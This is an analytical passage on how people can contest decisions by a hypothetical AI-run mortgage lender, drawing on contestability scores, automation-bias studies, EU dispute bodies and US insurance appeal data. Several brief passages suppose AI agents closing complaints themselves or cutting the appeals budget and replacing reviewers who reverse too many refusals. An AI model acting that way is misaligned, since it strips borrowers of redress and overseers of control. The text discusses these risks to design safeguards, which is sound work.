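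The workshop's organizers hoped for binding federal standards that built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In April 2025 his budget office told agencies that use "high-impact" AI to offer the people affected timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies have wide discretion over how to provide an appeal. The states have gone further, at least in regulating businesses. Landau and colleagues counted 12 states with laws on automated profiling in March 2024, none of which let people challenge the accuracy of an automated decision. California and Colorado have since created rights to an appeal or a human review, with the exceptions described earlier.

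### Attempts to measure and formalize contestability

A regulator or customer would find it useful to know how contestable a system is. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Contestability Assessment Score between 0 and 1. The organization fills in a questionnaire about eight properties of its system, divides its points for each property by the maximum, multiplies each result by a weight, and adds up the weighted results.

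| Property | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | A model that users can understand directly |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | Ordinary users can contest decisions, not just experts |
| Traceability | 0.12 | Detailed, lasting logs that users or auditors can see |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | Any safeguard against harmful behavior |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | Regular retraining or data updates in response to feedback |
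| Auditing | 0.10 | An independent outside audit |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | Ten items, such as clear timelines, no fees and several languages |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | Top ratings from users on ten statements |

Moreira and colleagues tried the score on three unnamed example systems, one that reads chest X-rays, one that decides on bank loans and one that recommends news. They assigned the points themselves. The X-ray system scored 0.551, and they calculated that more demanding reforms, such as outside audits and better access to logs, would raise it to 0.927. They gave the loan system 0.44, although the components in their table add up to 0.513. They also gave it full marks for safeguards they describe as minimal. These exercises show how to calculate the score, but not whether people who challenge a high-scoring system are more likely to get a wrong decision changed.

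A more basic problem is that strength in one property can offset failure in another. A system that let nobody contest anything would lose 0.12 for openness and 0.07 for ease, so it could still score 0.81, far above the X-ray system. It would be safer to require some properties of every system and use the score only to compare systems that have them.

Their formal definition is better in one respect:

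Contest(A) = α·X + β·S + γ·min SR(A, s)

Here X records whether the explanations of system A give everyone something they can act on, S records whether challenges to the system can succeed, and α, β and γ are weights. SR(A, s) is the success rate of challenges by stakeholder s, and the formula uses the lowest rate among stakeholders. This term would reveal a channel that works for people with lawyers but fails everyone else. The questionnaire's score leaves out success rates. It also leaves out the answer to the question about how autonomous the system is, so an AI-run lender would lose no points simply for operating without human oversight.

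*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) speculatively proposes a formal dialogue in which the affected person and a representative of the organization take turns giving arguments. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a youth loan because she is over 18. She replies that unemployed people under 25 also qualify. The lender points to her identity card, which gives her age as 26. If she has no stronger reply, such as proof that the card has the wrong date, the refusal stands. Either side can also reject a bare assertion, which forces the other to support it.

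This is close to the exchange Sarra has in mind, and an AI agent could conduct the lender's side of it at any hour. But someone has to set the rules for which kinds of argument count and which of two conflicting arguments is stronger. Dignum and colleagues allow people to dispute these rules as well. If an AI-run lender made the final decision on them, it would still be judging challenges to its own decisions.

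### One refusal from start to finish

Suppose a borrower's mortgage with the AI-run lender expires on 30 June. On 1 May the lender's agents refuse to renew it because they misread her new employment contract as temporary. She will have to repay the whole balance or sell her house.

She first needs the lender to tell her that it has refused her, that software made the decision, what the grounds were, and how she can challenge it. Landau and colleagues add that the notice should make clear what she would have to present. The lender must define in advance which events trigger a notice, and these must include the agents' failure to send her an offer. That failure is in effect a refusal, and without a trigger she may find out only when the mortgage expires.

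When the lender refuses an applicant, the system has to save a record that the agents cannot alter. Alfrink and colleagues list the state of the model, the inputs and the decision rules as things to record. The record should also contain the original documents and the information the agents extracted from them. Otherwise an agent that rereads the contract in June may correct the entry, and nobody will be able to tell why the lender refused her in May. The lender has to keep the record for at least as long as she can appeal or sue.

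To file her challenge, she needs an address where she can reach someone responsible. Dignum and colleagues ask whom people can face once an institution has replaced its human representatives with artificial agents. The lender has to name a person or outside body to handle complaints before the first one arrives, and prevent its AI agents from closing complaints themselves. Otherwise, a customer service agent might politely explain the refusal and mark the case as resolved. She may also need help, since many people can't afford a lawyer or time off work to deal with paperwork.

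Her challenge does her little good if she loses the house while she waits. The lender can leave an existing mortgage on its old terms until the review ends, and American law already gives similar protection to people who dispute credit card charges. It would be unreasonable, though, to make the lender pay out new loans to everyone who objects to a refusal. The lender's software needs a hold that every agent dealing with the loan must check, including those that collect debts and report to credit agencies. If only the complaints agent checks the hold, another agent may start to foreclose. Some borrowers will file hopeless challenges to gain time, so the review also needs a deadline. Moreira and colleagues' questionnaire has no question about whether a challenge suspends the decision, which is a serious omission.

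To reconsider the refusal, the reviewer needs the saved record, the borrower's new evidence, a standard for judging the decision, and the authority to reverse it. Even an excellent reviewer will probably repeat the agents' mistake if they see only a summary that lists the job as temporary.

If she wins, the lender has to renew the mortgage and undo the harm. Alfrink and colleagues cite reversal, a new decision and compensation as possible remedies. The reviewer's decision has to bind every agent, and the system has to record where it sent the refusal. If the lender has already reported the refusal to a credit agency, her next application elsewhere may fail because of a decision that no longer stands.

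The agents may have misread the same type of contract in other borrowers' files. The lender can find those cases if its records include the agents' intermediate steps in searchable form and someone is responsible for reopening cases in which nobody complained. Otherwise, each borrower has to discover the same mistake alone. The same search could also find everyone the agents refused under a bad rule, but helping them would require authority over the rule.

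### When AI agents made the decision

By the time the borrower files her challenge, the lender may have replaced the model it used to refuse her loan. Landau and colleagues say that a system must be able to reproduce a decision at the time of the challenge, which requires the organization to keep old versions, including the model's parameters. A lender that rents its model can't store the parameters, and the developer may withdraw the old version. The lender would need a contract that guarantees access to that version until the appeal period ends.

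Without the old model, a reviewer can still decide whether the lender should renew the mortgage, since that depends on the borrower's circumstances and the lender's standard. But the reviewer can no longer test why the old model refused her, for example by changing the name on her file and running it again. Running the new model is a poor substitute, because its decision does not show whether the old model's refusal was right.

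Even the same language model may give a different answer when someone runs it again, because these models usually generate text partly at random. Landau and colleagues require the same inputs to produce the same outputs, and note that some AI techniques may be incompatible with contestability and, depending on the context, should not be used. Read strictly, this requirement would rule out many AI agents. Saving the random seed and settings helps, although small differences in how computers do the calculations can still change the output. A complete record from the time of the decision is more reliable, because the reviewer can see what happened without rerunning the model.

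Rerunning the agent is a useful test but a bad way to decide an appeal. If the agent approves the borrower's file in 35% of runs and the lender answers her challenge by running it once more, she has a 35% chance of winning. If the lender runs it three times and accepts any approval, her chance rises to 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, although nothing about her case has changed. A lender that wanted to refuse her could require three approvals out of three, which would cut her chance to about 4%. Lenders should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and send any case with mixed results to a person.

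Decisions are also harder to review when several agents contribute to them. Suppose one agent reads the borrower's contract and reports that her job may be temporary. A second agent raises its estimate of her risk. A third has already told all the others to renew fewer risky loans this month, and a fourth sends the refusal. Each agent could accurately explain its own part, but no single agent made the decision. The reviewer therefore needs all the messages in order under one case number, including the third agent's general instruction, even though it doesn't mention the borrower.

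A reviewer could remove one message at a time and run the remaining steps again. If the refusal then disappears consistently, that message made a difference. If the refusal remains, the message may still have mattered, because the risk estimate and the monthly limit, for example, might each have been enough for a refusal, so removing only one changes nothing. The reviewer would have to test combinations of messages, several times each because the results vary randomly, and this quickly becomes impractical when agents exchange hundreds of messages.

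A better design would let only one component issue refusals and make it list the facts and rules that justify each one. The lender could defend the refusal only on those grounds. If the list said that the borrower's job was temporary and she proved that it was permanent, the refusal would be invalid, whatever the agents had said to one another. Sarra and Dignum and colleagues both distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it, and this design applies that distinction. The design would not catch an agent that discriminated against her but listed respectable grounds, so the reviewer would still need experiments to detect this.

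The list would also have to include the instruction to renew fewer risky loans. An agent wrote it, it affects every borrower whose mortgage expires that month, and it may be the real reason she is losing her house. She could prove that her job is permanent and still lose if the lender counts anyone who has recently changed jobs as risky. To contest the instruction itself, she would need a channel that accepts challenges to general rules and a human with authority to withdraw those rules.

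## Who reviews the decision, and how well

The borrower whose mortgage the agents refused to renew now has a saved record, proof of her permanent job and an address to send her complaint to. She still needs a reviewer to decide whether she is right. The reviewer could be an employee of the lender, a second AI system, an outside dispute body, a court or a regulator.

| Forum | Independence | Access to the record | Power to bind | Cost | Speed |
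|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person inside the organization | Low, since the organization pays the reviewer | Full, if the organization allows it | Whatever the organization grants | Free to the borrower; a salary for the lender | Days or weeks |
| A second AI system | Low, if the organization chooses the model and writes its instructions | Full, if the organization allows it | Only if the other agents have to follow its rulings | Very low | Minutes |
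| An outside dispute body | Moderate to high, depending on who funds and supervises it | Usually what the organization hands over | Depends on the law or contract | Often free to the borrower; a fee per case for the lender | Weeks or months |
| A court or regulator | High | Can order disclosure | Full, subject to appeal | High for a lawsuit, low for a complaint to a regulator | Months or years |

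The lender controls the forums with the easiest access to the record, while the most independent forums are slow and may meet resistance when they request the documents.

### People who check a machine's decisions

A reviewer inside the organization may rely too heavily on the software and simply agree with it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result: following incorrect advice and missing problems that the software did not flag. A reviewer might accept the agents' incorrect claim that the borrower's job is temporary, or fail to notice that the agents overlooked her savings.

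In 2022 the American scholar Ben Green used this research to criticize laws that rely on human oversight. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because having a human in the process gives agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame for the harm those algorithms cause. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it.

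Experiments partly support his view of human reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with suggestions labeled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favorable attitude toward AI.

Explanations may not help reviewers much. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions with AI advice, both with and without explanations about fairness. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.305). This measure includes agreement with both good and bad advice, so it shows how much participants relied on the AI but not how often it misled them.

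Other studies find that people often ignore software's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites several studies in which judges frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations. In another study it cites, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that participants switched to a wrong answer on a system's advice in 3.9% to 9.0% of cases, depending on the group.

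Even accounts of the same experiment differ. In 2019, Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict how defendants would behave before trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the score did not make people more accurate. But *Man and machine* reports that it did, although they were still less accurate than the algorithm alone. Both report that the score affected Black and white defendants differently.

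Much of the disagreement may come from who took part in the studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The four that found no bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Where studies of experts on such tasks did find bias, the evidence was much weaker. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticizes most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial tasks.

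A person who hears appeals also gets an explanation of what is wrong with the decision, along with evidence, which most participants in these experiments did not. The results therefore probably exaggerate how often a well-prepared reviewer would defer to the lender's agents. They may be a good guide to cases where the reviewer gets only a one-page summary and ten minutes per case.

Giving the reviewer an AI assistant can cause errors that average results may not show. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied a task close to the lender's business, checking the paperwork behind court orders against debtors who did not respond to a claim. Unassisted reviewers were right about the last payment date and the time limit for suing in 78% of cases, and reviewers with AI help were right in about 88%. But when the AI was wrong, assisted reviewers tended to do slightly worse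 than people working alone.

A made-up example with a much larger effect shows why this matters for appeals. Suppose reviewers are right 88% of the time on their own. With AI help, they are right 99% of the time when the AI is right, but only 40% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is right in 95% of routine cases, assisted reviewers get about 96% of them right, so the help makes them more accurate. But people mostly appeal when they think the system made a mistake. If the AI is right in only 60% of appeals, assisted reviewers get about 75% of them right (0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 40%) and would do better without the help.

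The lender can reduce this risk by having the reviewer read the borrower's documents and reach a provisional decision before seeing what the agents decided. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that asking people to commit first reduces over-reliance, and that explanations help when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the whole task. The lender could therefore show the reviewer the clause of the employment contract that the agents relied on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers need to know they may override the system, need training on cases it got wrong, and need protection from career penalties for overriding it when their employer measures output. The lender could also mix cases with known errors into her workload and count how many she catches, which would provide the kind of evidence Green asks for.

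### A second AI system as the reviewer

Automated review has worked well in tennis, where players have long been able to challenge a line call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system settle it. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026), which studies a similar system in baseball, cites research showing that Hawk-Eye review reduced umpires' errors on close calls overall. It also made umpires more inclined to call balls in, so a review system can change how people make the original decisions as well as correct their mistakes.

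Hawk-Eye works well as a forum because it is separate from the umpire, its ruling is final, and everyone agrees that the only question is where the ball landed. A second AI system could probably answer a similarly factual question, such as whether the borrower's contract is permanent. But no measurement can settle whether the lender should treat a recent change of job as a risk.

Language models also have weaknesses as reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared an AI system's assessments of scientific peer reviews with those of expert scientists. The system assessed several points in a single conversation, and its early judgments affected later ones. Once it had concluded that a reviewer was discussing the wrong paper, it rejected that reviewer's other points with almost identical reasoning, including points about the right paper. If a borrower opened with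 a confused argument, a similar system might dismiss her good ones too. The lender could have the system assess each argument in a separate conversation, but this would make it harder to see how the arguments fit together.

A reviewing model may also defer to the agents it is supposed to check. *Trusting the Tool* draws on research into automation bias to test whether language models that audit software for security flaws rely too heavily on another program's assurances. The lender should not assume that a model is immune to this bias. It could take the same precaution as with human reviewers and withhold the agents' conclusion until the model has reached its own.

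Article 22 of the GDPR requires a human in any case, but a second system could still be a useful filter. The lender could let it reverse refusals and send every refusal it would uphold to a person. Borrowers with obvious cases would win within minutes, and the human reviewer would have more time for the rest. A mistaken reversal would cost the lender money but wouldn't deprive anyone of a house.

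### What people want from a review

People who face automated decisions generally want a human to review those decisions. A University of Melbourne team analyzed responses to an Australian government paper on AI ethics, and a number of the responses emphasized human review. The team doubted there would be enough reviewers to handle the work (Pursuit, *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?*, 2021).

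In 2022, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues had participants choose between review processes that differed in who did the reviewing, how they did it and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick result. In a survey, they rated human review with participation as the fairest process, partly because they thought it gave them the best chance of winning. Their judgments of fairness therefore depended partly on the outcome they expected.

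Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, found mixed evidence that involving a human matters. In a 267-person experiment about a loan application, explanations and the option to appeal made the process seem fairer, but she found no evidence that human oversight did. In a later study, human intervention did have a positive effect, and people's views also depended on the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the data. Her interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals showed that people rely on officials and other third parties when they contest a decision, so a borrower may want an adviser as much as a human reviewer.

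These studies measured what people thought of a process, which is weak evidence of whether it produces correct decisions. A reviewer who listens courteously and then confirms every refusal might still be rated well. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research in China in which the outward forms of law made even online censorship seem more legitimate to respondents, although the law came without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair procedure, such as respectful treatment, had a larger effect.

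Abiri argues that people may reject even a system that performs well if they don't think those who run it have the right to decide, and that they need a "credible second look" from someone impartial. He adds that court-like bodies set up by a company can make the company's use of power more acceptable, but can't justify the company having that power. An AI-run lender should therefore measure satisfaction and accuracy separately, for example by asking borrowers how the review went and having outside experts decide a random sample of the same cases again.

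### Outside review under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a large working example of outside review. It lets people dispute decisions by online platforms, such as removing a post, suspending an account or leaving up content that someone reported. They can complain to the platform itself, go to court, or go to an independent body certified by a national regulator. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven such bodies, all currently free for users. The platform pays for the procedure whether it wins or loses.

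One of the largest is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. It asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) states that it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of them eligible, and took 65 days on average to decide. The outcomes were as follows:

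| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision | 1,714 | 17% |
| Decided for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of platform decisions in cases where it saw the disputed content. That rate can't be generalized to all platform decisions, because people choose which ones to dispute and platforms supplied the content in only some of those cases. Complaints made directly to platforms are far more common and succeed less often. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million decisions users contested this way.

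Users won 88% of their cases at Appeals Centre Europe, counting default decisions, but most of those wins came without any review of what they had posted. The problem was clearest with account suspensions, where platforms supplied enough material for a decision in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. An outside reviewer couldn't assess an AI-run lender's decision either if the lender said it couldn't find the borrower's file.

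The dispute bodies' decisions also don't bind platforms, though platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues give compliance figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where some of them work. User Rights found that TikTok handled content in line with the outcome in almost 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms in about 13%. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms.

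Appeals Centre Europe still lacks consistent data on whether platforms comply with its decisions. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in hate speech disputes brought by three civil society groups, but knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Users' control over the platforms is conditional, in Pettit's terms, because TikTok's users do much better than Meta's only because TikTok chooses to cooperate.

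Lawmakers knew of a stronger model, in which an outside body makes binding rulings. In 2018 and 2019 the researchers Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested it in a laboratory game that recreated content moderation, according to Sullivan and colleagues. Providers made more accurate decisions when users could appeal to such a body. Users paid a noticeable fee to appeal, but if they won, they got it back and the provider paid for the procedure. The final law made the rulings non-binding because experts and policymakers feared handing the work of courts to private bodies. It still lets the bodies charge users a small fee, but they compete for users and none now charges one.

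Drawing on their experience with a working group of platforms, Sullivan and colleagues argue that letting people complain for free encourages quantity over quality, and they call for research to test this. A refundable fee might well discourage weak complaints. But it could also deter a borrower who is behind on her mortgage, so a lender would have to waive it for people who can't pay.

The funding also raises questions about independence. RTÉ reports that Appeals Centre Europe started with a one-time grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board and is now funded by fees from platforms. The centre insists that it is independent, and its high reversal rate does not suggest that it favors platforms. Since users choose the body and platforms pay for each case, a body gains more financially by attracting users than by pleasing platforms. If an AI-run lender could choose its own dispute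 body, bodies would instead have a financial incentive to please the lender.

These bodies mostly accept the platforms' rules as given. Platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms, according to Commission figures that Isalia Stieffatre reports for Agence Europe. Appeals Centre Europe does not comment on general policy in its decisions. It can find that Facebook misapplied its nudity rule, for example, but will not say that the rule should change.

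### When a regulator steps in

Regulators have the powers that the dispute bodies lack. In August 2026, National Law Review reported that a European data protection authority had fined an online platform that deactivated people's accounts, and so cut off their income, when its software flagged suspected fraud or low ratings. No human had assessed the cases. The investigation followed complaints from 171 people. The company can still appeal.

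The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that the European Commission has also required Meta to improve its internal appeals. The Commission had provisionally found that users could not explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. Meta must now add a text box and let users attach up to three files. This helps everyone who appeals, whereas a dispute body can only correct one decision at a time. But the Commission took 31 months, from April 2024 to November 2026, to make these commitments binding, and Meta has another four months to carry them out, which would be far too late to save the borrower's house.

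Regulators can also strengthen the outside dispute bodies. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, prepared by outside researchers and published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but needs clearer law, better exchange of information and more cooperation in good faith. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* reports that the Commission is now evaluating the whole DSA, including the dispute bodies, and aims to finish by November 2027.

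For an AI-run lender, an outside body could hear borrowers' cases quickly, and a regulator could fine the lender for withholding records or ignoring rulings. The threat of a fine would discourage the lender from disobeying, and the regulator wouldn't have to decide each case.

### Does the reviewer have to be human?

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that people should have a general right to have a human decide their case. He considers four justifications for such a right: human decisions might be more accurate across the population, people might have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, machine decisions might lack proper reasoning or attention to the individual, and machine decisions might harm society more broadly. He finds that none of these supports a general right, and that courts could usually address concerns about due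 process, privacy and discrimination better by enforcing a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

Huq's example of Flint, Michigan, shows what people can lose by insisting on human decisions. The city had a highly effective machine learning tool for finding defective water pipes, but gave it up under community pressure in 2018. When people made the decisions instead, they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The mixed record of human reviewers also supports Huq's argument. If a second AI system corrected more of the lender's mistakes than a tired employee did, a borrower with a misread contract would be better off having the AI review it.

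Huq also retells a case that points the other way. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she was refused housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into it. A better system might have avoided the mistake, but under the existing one she needed a person to notice it.

In statistics, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, of the people it gives an 85% chance of repaying, 85% repay. But if 80% of all applicants repay, a model that gives everyone an 80% chance is perfectly calibrated and still can't tell a good risk from a bad one, so a court would have to demand more than calibration. A useful right would also have to cover how well the model separates good risks from bad ones, and whether it does so equally well for different groups.

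Even a well-calibrated model that met all these standards would not satisfy the applicant who has an 85% chance of repaying when the lender requires 90%. She thinks a lender with most of the town's mortgages should not turn away people who would probably repay, and no improvement in the model would answer that objection.

A human reviewer who had to apply the same threshold would also uphold the refusal. The applicant needs a forum with authority over the threshold, and Huq is right that appointing a human reviewer does not create one.

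An AI system could inform a debate about the threshold by estimating how many families would lose their homes at 90% and how much the lender would lose at 80%. But someone has to decide how to weigh the families against the money. If AI agents set the threshold and another AI system ruled on objections to it, the people who live with the threshold would have no control over it, even if it was sensible. That lack of control is a much stronger reason for human authority than accuracy is.

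Huq writes mainly about governments, where elected representatives can set a program's aims before software applies them. He suggests that arguments about a right to a human decision are really about when humans take part, since people also help build machine systems. In an AI-run organization such as Luna's shop, humans may be involved very little at that early stage. The less humans decide at the start, the more the people affected need humans who can reconsider the rules later.

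### What an AI-run organization would have to bring in

An AI-run lender with no staff would have to bring in enough reviewers who understand both lending and the agents' typical errors. If the lender makes 10,000 decisions a month, borrowers contest 2% of them and each review takes an hour and a half, the reviews take 300 hours a month. That is work for about two full-time people, and too much for a single director who signs off on appeals between other duties.

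The agents must have no control over the reviewers' pay or tenure. An agent with a cost-cutting target might reduce the appeals budget or replace a reviewer who reversed too many refusals, even if no one told it to weaken the process. The lender could pay an outside review body in advance for a fixed term, and let only a regulator or court end the contract early.

Reviewers also need direct access to the records, so that they don't have to rely on the lender to send them, as the DSA bodies rely on platforms. A default decision in the borrower's favor would be much more useful if an AI-run lender's software carried it out automatically. For example, if the file did not arrive within a week, the mortgage would continue on its old terms. Compliance would be easier to guarantee this way than it is at Meta, where people decide whether to restore each post. But whoever can rewrite the software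 can remove the guarantee, so the lender's license or contracts should also require compliance.

Finally, the reviewers have authority over the agents' rules only if someone gives it to them. The owners might let them suspend an instruction, such as the one to renew fewer risky loans, until a named person approves it. But the owners have much less reason to let an outsider suspend their own instruction to make a profit.

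## What individual appeals correct and what they leave in place

A reviewer with no authority over the agents' rules can still correct individual decisions, but the benefit depends on how many people appeal. American health insurers have the best figures, because they deny millions of requests and federal rules require many of them to report the results. Humans direct these insurers and have automated part of the work, so their record is only a rough guide to an AI-run lender.

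### How many people appeal

Insurers often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, which is known as prior authorization. KFF, a health policy research organization, studied the private plans within Medicare, the federal program for older and disabled people, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). It found that these plans denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, so appeals changed about 9% of all denials.

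Appeals are much rarer among people who buy their own insurance on the federal marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for treatment that patients had already received. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, and patients appealed roughly 263,000 of these denials, or 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, though its counts give 63%. Either way, appeals reversed around one denial in 900. Some patients who didn't appeal didn't need to, because their provider could send a new claim instead.

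KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, which cover non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025.

| Type of plan | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% |

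The Medicare Advantage success rate looks lower than in 2024, but KFF calculated the two figures differently, so the drop may not be real. One possible reason for the gap between the types of plan is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to review first appeals more carefully.

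Many people don't appeal because they don't know they can. A 2023 KFF survey found that only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Others give up. The Los Angeles Times article *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes Amy Smith, a teacher with bile duct cancer whose insurer repeatedly refused to pay for a liver transplant. She won with the help of a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, and got her new liver in May. Such tools could greatly increase the number of appeals.

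An appeal may also succeed too late to help. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* describes the case of Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana. In 2009 the state's automated system cut off her benefits because she had missed an appointment while in hospital. Her appeal succeeded the day after she died.

### What a high success rate leaves open

The people who appeal Medicare Advantage denials aren't a random sample, so their success rate doesn't imply that four in five denials are wrong. Doctors are more likely to fight a denial they think they can reverse, which pushes the success rate up. But patients who are too ill or confused to appeal may include many whom the insurer treated badly.

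Simple bounds show how little appeals reveal by themselves. Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal and *s* the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose that every successful appeal corrects a mistake and every unsuccessful one confirms a sound decision. The share of all denials that were wrong, *e*, then lies somewhere in this range:

a·s ≤ e ≤ a·s + (1 − a)

The lower end assumes that none of the people who did not appeal had a good case, and the upper end assumes that all of them did. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, *a* is 0.115 and *s* is 0.807, so the error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

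To narrow the range, someone has to check a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* did this with 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases. An estimated 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, as in 2024, more than eight in ten appeals succeeded, a rate about six times the error rate in the sample.

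An error rate of 13% is still serious. Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* reports an estimated 1,631 wrong denials in a week, or nearly 85,000 a year at the same pace. According to Advisory Board (2022), the insurers reversed about 3% of their denials. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, they fixed less than a quarter of the wrong denials.

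A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer erred. At one large medical practice in Illinois, about 60% of the denials overturned on appeal began with an administrative problem such as missing records, its chief revenue officer told the Los Angeles Times. If the doctor forgot to attach a scan, the insurer may have been right to deny coverage based on the records it had.

The success rate also depends on how readily the organization reverses its decisions. If an insurer denied every request and then granted every appeal, its appeals would have a 100% success rate. But if only 11.5% of patients appealed, it would still avoid paying for the other 88.5%. KFF found that Centene, one of the largest insurers, reversed 95.5% of the Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed in 2024, while Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene may be fairer on appeal or more careless in its initial decisions,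 but these two percentages are not enough to determine which.

### A lender that makes 10,000 mistakes

Suppose a national AI-run lender wrongly refuses loans to 10,000 people a year. If 2% of them (200 people) appeal and 80% of those win, the lender corrects 160 refusals, or 1.6% of its mistakes. The other 9,840 people go without a loan they should have had.

A better reviewer would barely help, because even if all 200 appeals succeeded, the lender would correct only 2% of its mistakes. To correct half of them at the present success rate, 62.5% of the applicants it wrongly refused would have to appeal, which is more than five times the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage.

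But the 160 successful appeals also provide information about the other 9,840 cases. Suppose the reviewer records the cause of each mistake, and 60 reversals a year, an average of 5 a month, involve employment contracts that the agents misread. If the mistakes are independent and their underlying rate stays the same, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* reversals is e⁻⁵·5ᵏ/k!. The chance of 14 or more is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities for 0 to 13, or about 0.0007. A month with 14 reversals is therefore very unlikely by chance alone, and someone should find out what changed.

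If the lender tracks 50 causes separately, it makes 600 such checks a year and should expect a false alarm every two or three years, which is a tolerable rate. The alarm is less reliable at catching moderate faults. The table assumes that the 1.6% correction rate also holds for misread contracts.

| Average reversals per month | Wrong refusals per month behind them | Chance that a month reaches 14 |
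|---|---|---|
| 5 (the usual rate) | About 310 | 0.07% |
| 10 | About 625 | 14% |
| 15 | About 940 | 64% |

The alarm would probably go off within two months if an update tripled the errors, but a doubling would take seven months on average to set it off, and the lender would wrongly refuse more than 2,000 extra people in that time. Adding up the counts over half a year would make a doubling much easier to see, because there would be about 60 reversals instead of the expected 30.

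The test has two weaknesses that better statistics won't fix. It detects only changes, so if the agents have misread contracts since the lender opened, 5 a month looks normal. It also depends on how many people appeal, so an article that teaches borrowers how to complain could set off the alarm without any new fault, and a longer complaint form could keep it from going off while a real fault spread.

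Now suppose the agents read every contract correctly but raise the chance of repaying that a borrower needs from 90% to 95%. Thousands of people who would have got loans last year don't get them this year. Those who appeal can't show that the agents misapplied the threshold, so the reviewer upholds every refusal and the number of reversals doesn't change.

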